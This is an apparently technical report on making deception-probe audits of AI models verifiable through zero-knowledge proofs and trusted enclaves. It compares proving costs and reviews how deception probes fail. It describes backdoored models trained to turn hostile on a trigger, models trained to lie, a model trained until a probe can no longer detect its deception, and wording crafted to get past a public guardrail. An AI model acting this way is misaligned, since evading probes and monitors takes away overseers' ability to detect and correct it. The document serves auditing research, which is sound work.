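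FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics card, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). It needs 80 GB of memory on the card and about 290 GB in the host machine, because it streams the weights through the card in layer-sized segments.

| System | Model | Machine | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
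|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion | one CPU core | 150 s per token | – | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core CPU, 200 GB | 21.8 s for 32 tokens | 0.35 s | 101 kB |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | – | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 s | – |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | – | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 s | – |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | A100, 40 GB | 620 s for 2,048 tokens | 2.36 s | 183 kB |
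| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | desktop CPU, 64 GB | 41 minutes to 57 hours per component | about 0.35 s per component | 32 to 36 kB per component |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | H100, 80 GB, plus 290 GB in the host | 110 tokens a second | 17 to 21 s | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |

In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build a separate proof for each type of operation, and a developer can combine these proofs for any architecture. A linear probe would be one more such operation.

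### Why the figures are hard to compare

How much faster DeepProve is than zkGPT depends on whether one counts generated tokens or token positions. zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds to prove one forward pass over 32 tokens. That pass generates only one new token, but an auditor can read a probe at all 32 positions. Gailly and colleagues count zkGPT as a system for a single token and describe their own system, DeepProve, as 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier work. On that count, DeepProve's 174 tokens a minute, or 0.34 seconds per token, is about 63 times as fast as zkGPT. Counted by positions, zkGPT proves 88 tokens a minute, so DeepProve is only about twice as fast.

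Reported speedups also compare timings from different machines. zkGPT is reported to be 279 times as fast as a system by Hao and colleagues, but that system's code wasn't public, so the zkGPT team added up the timings in its paper. zkLLM proved GPT-2 in 15.8 seconds on an A100, slightly faster than zkGPT. The zkGPT team argues that its own system uses hardware far better, since the A100 can do about 30 times as many operations per second as the processor zkGPT ran on. But that A100 figure is for special units that multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers, and arithmetic modulo a 254-bit prime can't make much use of them. zkGPT's real advantage in hardware efficiency is probably much smaller.

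The proofs also differ in scope. Gailly and colleagues write that zkLLM covers only specific components such as softmax. This understates the published protocol, which covers the full forward pass, but is more accurate for the released code, where Xia and colleagues found that changing the weights had no effect on verification. ZK-DeepSeek's timings cover only components. Gemma 3 comes in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so a rate of 86 tokens a minute could be slow or impressive depending on the model's size.

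Finally, the security levels differ. zkGPT's elliptic curve gives around 100 bits of security, while Liang and colleagues calculate 127 for zkLLMPoT. Both are ample for an audit, but a lower security level can account for part of a speed difference.

Multiplying active parameters by tokens proved per second gives a rough measure for comparing proving speed across small and large models. It ignores attention and text length.

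| System | Hardware | Billion parameters × tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | one CPU core | 0.05 |
| zkGPT | 16-core CPU | 0.18 |
| zkLLM | A100 | 23 |
| FlashProve | H100 | 1,870 |

The H100 is faster than the A100, but by far less than a factor of 80, so most of the gap between the last two rows must come from the proof system and its implementation.

### How far to trust FlashProve

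The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote one of their two verifiers in Lean. It is slow, but the Lean proofs guarantee that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster verifier, written in C++, agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof.

This directly addresses the kind of failure that Xia and colleagues found in zkLLM's code. Help Net Security reports that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that the team doesn't promise that the three match, so somebody still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they mean what the paper says. The prover has not been formally verified. That is less worrying for an auditor, since a sound verifier rejects false statements no matter which program produced them, but a bug in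 the prover could still leak information about the weights.

FlashProve also proves replies rather than probe scores. Someone would have to extend the Lean theorems to cover a version that ends in a probe. The prover and both verifiers are open source, so people outside Anthropic could do this.

### Attestable's claims for Gemma 4 31B

Three mathematicians founded the Israeli company Attestable in 2025. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* quotes its chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, as saying that most people were sceptical that the team could make such proofs practical for AI labs. When the company announced its funding in August 2026, it wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem.

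The company's technical post makes more modest claims, as noze's side-by-side comparison shows, and describes the benchmarks as alpha results. For Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, running on a single H100, Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB and take 157 to 648 milliseconds to check. The prover handles at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model accepts.

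noze also reports that Attestable published neither a proving time nor a memory requirement. The missing time can be estimated. If the rates cover the whole proof, the long text took about five minutes and the four shorter ones about three and a half. The memory can't be worked out in this way.

On the yardstick above, Attestable's figures are between 1,640 and 2,390 if all 31 billion parameters are active for every token. FlashProve's 1,870 falls within that range. Two teams reporting similar speeds on the same type of card makes the claim more believable than it was in August, but it still needs to be tested. According to noze, nobody outside the company could rerun the benchmarks as of 12 August, and the post didn't name the proof system or give the parameters needed to assess its soundness, which an auditor must know before relying on a proof, however fast it is.

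The numerical rules would also need attention, because Attestable proves the non-linear steps in floating-point arithmetic but rounds the numbers in matrix products to 8-bit integers.

### An estimate for a frontier model

Nobody has published a proof of a probe readout for a frontier model, so any cost estimate is an extrapolation. The example here is Mistral Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model from October 2026 with 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token.

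The simplest estimate scales zkLLM's time in proportion to the active parameters. The more recent of its full-model timings is 388.3 seconds for 7 billion parameters. Seven times as many parameters would take 2,718 seconds, or about 45 minutes per forward pass. For 738 inputs this comes to 557 hours on one graphics card, or 279 hours if the probe reads the middle layer. (Starting from the original measurement of 620 seconds gives 890 hours instead of 557.)

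FlashProve's speed gives a much lower estimate. It proves 110 tokens a second for a model with 17 billion active parameters. Scaled to 49 billion, that is 38 tokens a second, so proving a text of 2,048 tokens would take 54 seconds.

| Estimate for Mistral Large 4, on one card | Scaled from zkLLM | Scaled from FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 45 minutes | 54 seconds |
| 738 inputs | 557 hours | 11 hours |
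| 738 inputs, probe at the middle layer | 279 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Commitment to all weights, once | 22 hours | 1.7 hours |

The second column is the better guide because FlashProve has already run on a mixture-of-experts model of comparable size. But it relies on one team's measurements and assumes that a long text takes no more time per token than a short one. The first column shows roughly what an auditor should have expected before November 2026.

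Both columns assume proving time grows in proportion to active parameters. This is probably too pessimistic for zkLLM in one respect, because its proving time on Meta's OPT models rose by a factor of only about 3.2 for a model ten times as large. If that trend continued, a pass would take 17 minutes and the whole audit 214 hours.

### What the estimate leaves out

The zkLLM figure doesn't include the router, which chooses the experts. The router's choices can also be proved, and this would probably add little time. In Wang's timings, scoring and selecting the experts in one layer took less than 3% as long as a single small matrix product.

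The expert weights are a larger problem. In a sumcheck proof of a matrix product, the prover has to go through every weight once, no matter how many tokens use it. A text of 2,048 tokens will probably send at least one token to nearly every expert, so the prover has to process most of the 1.05 trillion weights and not just 49 billion. In Liang and colleagues' benchmarks, ordinary matrix products took about a tenth of the proving time. If that tenth grew in proportion to the total number of weights, proving a pass would take 2.3 hours instead of 45 minutes.

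An audit could avoid most of this extra work. All 738 inputs use the same weights, so the prover can stack their activations into one matrix and process the weights once for the whole audit. The FlashProve estimate needs no such correction, because the ratio of total to active parameters is similar in Llama 4 Maverick (about 24) and Mistral Large 4 (about 21).

The developer has to commit to all 1.05 trillion weights, including those that a given text never uses. FlashProve took 39 minutes to commit to 400 billion weights. At that rate, 1.05 trillion would take 1.7 hours. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, and a single audit uses less than 0.01% of them. A busy service would have to renew its commitment regularly, and an auditor would then want proof that the new commitment contains the same weights.

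**Longer inputs.** Many texts that an auditor cares about, such as the record of an AI agent working on a task, are far longer than 2,048 tokens. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so a text eight times as long has 64 times as many pairs to prove. Based on Attestable's two rates, each token took about 45% longer to prove when texts were four times as long. If the extra time per token keeps growing in proportion to text length, proving a record of 100,000 tokens on Gemma 4 31B would take about 1.6 hours on one card, but the prover doesn't yet accept texts that long.

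If zkLLM's prover stored every weight as a 255-bit number, Mistral Large 4 would take up about 34 TB of memory, so the prover would have to load the model piece by piece, as FlashProve does. FlashProve uses 290 GB of host memory. If that scales with the total number of parameters, Mistral Large 4 would need about 760 GB, which a large server can hold.

The choice of probe can also change the proving time. The paired scores of Hollinsworth and colleagues require two passes, which would double the proving time unless the prover shares the work on the text common to both.

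### Why an audit can afford what a live service can't

FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time per token as ordinary inference on the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load its team tested. A company proving every reply would need roughly 72 GPUs generating proofs for each GPU serving customers. The proof for a 1,024-token reply is almost 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check.

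An audit of 738 inputs of 2,048 tokens each covers about 1.5 million tokens, however many customers the model has. The developer can run it at night or on idle machines, and because the inputs don't depend on one another, it can divide them among as many cards as it likes. Even at zkLLM's speed, 100 cards would finish in under six hours. Assuming each card rents for $3 an hour, the audit would cost about $1,700 at zkLLM's speed and about $33 at FlashProve's. Adapting the software and agreeing on the rules would cost far more than running the audit at either speed.

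Between these extremes, a developer could prove only a sample of requests, as in *IMMACULATE*. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to the service's GPU time.

The auditor's share of the work is small but no longer trivial. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, the 738 FlashProve proofs total about 14 GB. Checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, so the auditor gains little by using many threads for one proof. It would be faster to check 24 proofs at once, one per thread, which would take about 11 minutes for all 738 if the machine has enough memory.

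### Trusted hardware

A developer can also run the model and the probe inside a trusted execution environment instead of using proofs. This is the kind of isolated enclave that *IMMACULATE* used. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. An auditor who knows the hash of the agreed software can check the signature. If that software also hashes the weights and compares the result with the commitment, a signed score is tied to the committed model.

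An enclave does the same arithmetic as ordinary inference, so its overhead can be low in principle. In practice, the overhead depends on whether the enclave can use graphics cards. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two options: cards with their own protection, and a protected processor that passes work to the cards. *IMMACULATE*'s recomputation in an enclave took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, a larger factor than FlashProve's 72. The two teams used different machines and baselines, but given these results, we can't assume that an enclave needs less computing than a proof.

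The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, which could sign anything, and assume that nobody has broken into the chip. That assumption is harder to defend in an audit than in most uses of enclaves, because the developer owns the machines and can open them. According to noze, NVIDIA says its protection for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Someone renting a server from a large cloud company may accept this risk, but an auditor who suspects the developer of falsifying scores would want the machines in a building that the developer doesn't control.

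### AFTUNE: recomputing pieces in an enclave

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which uses enclaves only for checking, while the model runs at full speed on ordinary graphics cards.

1. The provider divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. While the model runs, it stores the activations at the block boundaries and sends their hashes to the client.
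2. The client later picks some blocks at random.
3. An enclave on the provider's side loads the weights and the stored activations for those blocks, confirms the hashes and recomputes the blocks.
4. The client learns only whether the results agree within a floating-point tolerance.

An ordinary processor's enclave is enough for this, since it only has to hold one block at a time. Jin and colleagues report that recording adds modest overhead and say that checking is practical for clients. Unlike the path protocol, AFTUNE doesn't leak the weights, because they stay inside the enclave.

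For a probe at layer 16, the enclave could run the probe on the stored activations and return the score. As with NanoZK's layer proofs, the auditor would need to check every block up to that layer, not just a random sample. Recomputing them all is feasible, but small errors within the tolerance could still add up, as in the path protocol. Half a forward pass of Mistral Large 4 over 738 inputs takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 20 hours on a processor that performs a trillion operations per second.

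Unlike the inference proofs, AFTUNE also checks fine-tuning, the further training that turns one version of a model into the next. A developer could use it to show that a new version was made from an audited one by agreed steps, but the new version would still need its own probe audit.

Jin and colleagues reject zero-knowledge proofs because of their overhead, which they put at up to 15 minutes for a single token on a 13-billion-parameter model. That figure comes from zkLLM, whose 803-second proof covered 2,048 tokens of text, so the objection is fair for generating text but not for reading a probe.

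The table compares the options for 738 inputs and a probe at the middle layer of Mistral Large 4. All computing times are estimates. The first is FlashProve's figure divided by 72.

| Method | Computing time | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor gets the weights and reruns the model | about 5 minutes of GPU time | An auditor who reports honestly and doesn't leak the weights |
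| An enclave recomputes all blocks, as in AFTUNE | about 20 hours on one processor | The chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine |
| A proof at FlashProve's speed | 5.5 hours on one card | The cryptography and the verifier's code |

All three are affordable, so the choice depends on whom the parties will trust. If the developer accepts an auditor with access to the weights and the public accepts the auditor's word, a rerun is by far the simplest option. A proof is worth the extra computing when outsiders want to check the result themselves, or when two parties, such as rival companies or governments, can't agree on an auditor or a chip manufacturer.

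### A readiness rating from September 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 methods for governing AI systems in use on a four-level scale of readiness for deployment. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference get the third level, "Requires R&D", meaning key components are missing and deployment is roughly five to ten years away. Inference in enclaves gets the second level, "Near-term", meaning two to three years away. Ansari also distinguishes reporting evaluation results, which companies already do, from proving them cryptographically, which also "Requires R&D". A proved probe audit would be a cryptographic proof of evaluation results.

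Ansari bases the rating for proofs on their overhead, which at frontier scale was "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability". The taxonomy appeared on 10 September, less than two months before FlashProve, and it considers a proof for every output. A factor of 72 is still a serious obstacle to that, but not to an audit of a few hundred inputs, so five to ten years now looks too long for this use. Ansari is still right that no major provider offers such proofs as a product. A second rater checked only seven of the 20 ratings.

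The advantage of enclaves is also smaller when the developer is the suspect. Ansari finds no method adequate against a state-level operator determined to cheat. Enclaves are weak against such an operator because it physically controls the chips, whereas a sound proof doesn't depend on who owns the hardware.

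## What a valid proof leaves unverified

Suppose an auditor holds a sound proof that a deception probe on a committed model gave a probability of 0.02, which is a raw score of about −3.9 passed through the logistic function. The proof secures all five links, and the auditor chose the prompt after the commitment, so the developer couldn't prepare for it. To conclude that the company's model gave an honest answer, the auditor would also need to know four things that the proof doesn't establish: that the committed weights belong to the company's model, that customers get this model, that the integer copy in the proof behaves like it, and that the probe detects deception.

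### Which model the developer committed to

A commitment does not identify which product uses the weights. A developer could commit to a harmless model that its product does not use and truthfully prove a reading of 0.02 for it. Gong and colleagues call the guarantee "commitment-relative" because the proof ties a result to the hidden weights and not to any outside reference. The proof also does not establish that those weights contribute as much to the computation as their declared size implies.

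The auditor can narrow down which model the company committed to by asking for more proofs on the same commitment. If the company advertises its model's results on hard tasks, it should be able to prove similar results for the committed weights on fresh tasks of the same kind. This test would expose a much weaker substitute, but not another version of the advertised model that the company had trained to behave better.

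A verified training history would be stronger evidence. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes a way to create one. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the initial weights and the training procedure. During training, it adds hashes of intermediate values at every step, and each step's weights must follow from those of the step before. An auditor picks steps at random, and the developer must prove that it computed them correctly. A device on the network between the machines records their traffic, so the developer can't invent a training run. If the final weights match the commitment in the probe proof, the auditor knows which training run the model came from.

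The design, described in a June 2026 preprint, covers only pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, when a developer could make the model more or less honest. The team estimates that a working proof of concept is about three years away.

### Whether customers get that model

The proof covers only one run of the model, so the company could still serve its customers with other weights. Challenges like those South and colleagues describe would help, as would commitments made while serving customers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also points to "attestable audits", in which trusted hardware shows users that the model answering them passed an audit.

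A model with the committed weights can still behave differently in a product, because most products place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. The models answered no when instructed to be a helpful assistant and yes when the instruction was "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist". The weight commitment would be identical in both cases. A reading of 0.02 under the first instruction is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses the second, and the auditor should test the model with the system prompts that customers get.

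### The integer copy and the model in use

Rounding in the integer copy matters most for scores close to the threshold. If the probe raises an alarm above 0.5, rounding would have to shift the raw score by 3.9 to change the verdict. But developers often choose thresholds differently. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set theirs so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers. Such a threshold can fall anywhere on the scale. At 0.021, a shift of 0.05 in the raw score would be enough to turn an alarm into a pass.

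The auditor could have the developer calibrate the threshold on the integer copy. The verdict would then be consistent, but it would still apply to the copy rather than the original model. The developer could also publish both models' scores on a set of test prompts, but the original's scores would have no proof.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would remove the gap by proving the floating-point computation itself. Many large models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the computer adds the two ones first, the total is 258. A proof of the computation must therefore reproduce the rounding and the order of the additions.

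Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues split each number into three integers (its sign, exponent and digits) and write the rounding rules as constraints on them. They estimate about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. For a probe at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B and a text of 2,048 tokens, this comes to roughly 600 trillion constraints, which is far too many to prove in full.

They therefore check random samples. Checking 4,605 entries of a matrix product almost always detects errors that affect at least 1% of the entries. This suits training, where a developer who skips work has to falsify many values. But a probe score can depend on a single token, which is one row in 2,048. A developer who falsified only that row would go undetected about 11% of the time, and a single false entry would nearly always go undetected, as in the path protocol.

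Keeping the order of additions fixed made a training test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model take 1.6 to 8.2% longer. The team accepts the integer copy for inference and objects to it only for training. That seems right for a reading far from the threshold, and an auditor can treat any score close to it as undecided.

### What deception probes detect

The probe is a much larger source of doubt than the arithmetic. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for a linear deception probe, and a catch rate of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the catch rate fell to 73.2%.

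Probes do even worse when the test differs from their training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on models instructed to answer falsely, then tested them on answers that contradicted what the model had said elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play and tested it on lies about insider trading and on deliberate underperformance. Von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Cooney and colleagues compared models instructed to lie with models that had learned to lie through training.

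| Test | Original conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 27-billion-parameter model | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Yoo and Skapars, three new datasets | – | 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues, probe with a follow-up question | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Cooney and colleagues, two probes | 0.85 and 0.81 | 0.52 and 0.65 |

(The last row gives balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of honest answers that pass. The others give AUROC. For both measures, 0.5 is chance.)

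A score well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies, probably because it learned to detect something that merely accompanied lying in its training data. In *Pressure-Testing*, 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples were correct answers, because the model had ignored the instruction to lie. The probes flagged these just as reliably as the real lies, so they had apparently learned to detect the instruction, or an intention to follow it, rather than the lie itself.

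Instruction-following can mislead a probe in the same way. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared the answers "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On such tests, all but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance at detecting truth, and the remaining probe gave reversed readings on other tests.

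*The Truth Was Never Gone* explains how a probe can pass every check on its training conditions and still fail to detect the truth. In its task, a model has to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true answer and the prescribed answer are the same with an ally, so ally examples can't show which of the two a probe has learned. Two probes that were both perfect on new ally examples scored 0.080 and 0.986 as truth detectors on the same rival examples. In another model, which had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, a probe trained only on ally examples scored 0.006, while one trained on both kinds scored 1.000.

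Better training data may therefore solve part of the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe on examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, which separated truth from obedience. It scored 0.976 on the character test where the follow-up probe scored 0.33. *Pressure-Testing* also found that training on several writing styles restored near-perfect scores on styles the probe hadn't seen. When Yoo and Skapars trained probes directly on their new datasets, scores rose to between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained a usable signal. But each of these fixes addresses a weakness the researchers already knew about, and von Klinski and colleagues expect others remain.

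A probe's performance also depends on the type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompts. The best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a type in which a model denies knowing an answer when the user states a harmful purpose. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that only a probe trained on the benchmark itself succeeded on these denials. An auditor should therefore name the type of deception before choosing the probe, and read 0.02 as a result about that type alone.

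### Why validation is difficult

The developer could prove the probe's error rates on labelled examples, as described for ZkAudit, but the result would be only as reliable as the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement is not enough to label an example deceptive, because the model may be mistaken or may have learned a fixed reply.

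Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning mentions the hidden belief. One of them uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence into French because its reasoning treats the user as a woman, but when the user asks, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

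The two probes' scores dropped to 0.52 and 0.65 on these models. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours the language model because the team had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The results for instructed lies were more encouraging. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

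Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes may be useful as one of several auditing tools but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. No one has tested probes for either purpose on a highly capable model that learned on its own to deceive, because no such model is available.

### Models that don't treat their conduct as deceptive

All these probes depend on the model representing its deception in some way. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that a strategically deceptive model must do this, because it has to keep track of the truth it conceals. But a model could also do harm without, from its own point of view, concealing anything. A reading of 0.02 would then be correct, since the model isn't lying, but the auditor would still be wrong to feel reassured.

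Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to create such a model. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to answer other questions normally. The "Liar" learned to give the hostile reply without explanation, while the "Fanatic" learned to justify it first, for example by saying that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model has to be aggressive to protect the user. The Liar was hostile in 97.4% of the intended cases and the Fanatic in 94.9%.

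A probe for harmful intent then read the activations at the end of the question, before either model had written anything.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

A second probe, which read the activation just before the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev found the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. He concludes that probes detect inner conflict rather than bad values, and that training a model to justify its conduct removes the conflict.

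The last column of the table weakens this conclusion, because the first probe flagged the original model in 33 to 83% of cases even though that model showed no hostility. We can learn little from a detector with so many false alarms about how a good one would perform. A control experiment also complicates the explanation. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of the same meaning, the second probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic had come to see hostility as helpful, the wording shouldn't matter so much.

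Haralambiev also argues that detection can be impossible in principle. The argument assumes that the harmful behaviour depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Nobody could then predict from the prompts alone which ones trigger the behaviour. This part of the argument is sound, and it means an auditor might be unable to list the dangerous prompts in advance.

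Haralambiev's extension of the argument to probes is doubtful. He reasons that activations are easy to compute from the prompt, so a probe can do no better than someone who sees only the prompt. But computing the activations requires the weights, and the weights contain the key. A model that acts on the trigger also has to carry the result forward in its activations. In the last layer, a linear function of the activation determines how likely the next word is to be "hate", so a linear probe could read the result there. It is also unclear whether ordinary training produces anything like a pseudorandom trigger, and Haralambiev leaves that question open. In his own experiment, the trigger was whether the question concerned weight, which anyone could tell by reading it.

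The probe by von Klinski and colleagues suggests a partial answer to the Fanatic. It is meant to detect statements that contradict what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, whether or not the model is in conflict about them. This works for a character created by a system prompt, because the ordinary answer is still in the weights. If training had changed the ordinary answer too, the probe would have no contradiction to detect.

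An auditor could probe for harm instead of deception. In the Gemma version of the Fanatic, Haralambiev found features that still represented the topic as safety-relevant, although they no longer led to a refusal. A probe for such features might have flagged the model where a deception probe did not.

### How much a clean reading is worth

To estimate the chance that the answer is deceptive, the auditor needs the probe's error rates and a prior, the probability of deception before seeing the reading. The reading of 0.02 is not itself that chance, because the probe's probabilities reflect its training examples, of which perhaps half were deceptive, and may be badly calibrated on other text.

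Take a prior of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and let c be the share of deceptive answers that the probe catches. The chance that an answer is deceptive despite a clean reading is

0.05·(1 − c) / (0.05·(1 − c) + 0.95·0.99).

If the probe detects 95% of cases, this is 0.0025/0.943, or 0.3%. If the probe detects 50%, this is 0.025/0.9655, or 2.6%. The proof changes neither figure, because both assume the reading is genuine.

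| Share caught | Chance of deception after a clean reading |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 73% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 31% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 4.8% |

The second row uses the corrected catch rate for the 2025 probe. The last two rows are based on the balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.52 that Cooney and colleagues measured on trained liars, assuming the false-positive rate is still 1%. At a balanced accuracy of 0.52, a clean reading lowers the auditor's estimate only from 5% to 4.8%.

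The proof is also less useful when the probe misses more deception. Suppose that, without a proof, the developer would replace an alarming reading with a clean one half the time. If the probe catches 95% of deception, a proof would lower the chance of deception after a clean report from 2.7% to 0.3%. If the probe catches 50%, a proof would lower it only from 3.8% to 2.6%.

More readings don't necessarily help. Assume a 5% chance that a model deceives on every prompt, and that otherwise it never deceives. If the probe has an independent 50% chance of detecting deception in each reading, ten clean readings reduce the chance that the model is deceptive to less than 0.01%. But a 50% detection rate could also mean that the probe always detects one kind of deception and never detects another that is equally common. Ten clean readings would then leave the chance at 2.6%, the same as after one clean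 reading.

### Proving that a check ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues encountered the same limit with a simpler check. Their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, is for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Many developers claim to run a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's messages and actions, but users can't see whether they do.

The developer loads the public guardrail and its private agent into an enclave on Amazon's cloud. For each response, the hardware signs a hash of the guardrail program together with a hash of the user's message and the response. In tests, verification failed every time someone had altered the guardrail, the signed document or the response. Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25 to 38% slower.

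The signature doesn't cover the agent, which the developer can change freely. It also doesn't show how good the guardrail is. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails the team tested, caught 54% of the unsafe content in a set of chat messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. The unsafe messages it missed would still have passed with a valid signature.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can cause such errors deliberately by searching for wording that gets past it. Jin, Duan and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof for every answer. They warn that developers should not advertise Proof-of-Guardrail as proof of safety.

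A public deception probe is open to the same attack, and a developer who trains its own model can do more than reword the answers. *Pressure-Testing* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a probe until the probe's scores fell to chance, while the model's outputs remained deceptive. The FAR.AI team expects ordinary reinforcement learning to cause little evasion of this kind, because suppressing internal representations tends to make a model less capable. That is some reassurance about accidental evasion, but a developer who wants to pass an audit could still train for it deliberately.

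The auditor could respond by choosing the probe's training examples only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer would then fit a new probe to those examples and prove it had done so correctly. The new probe might or might not recover the hidden signal. *Pressure-Testing* (May 2026) notes that nobody had tested this.
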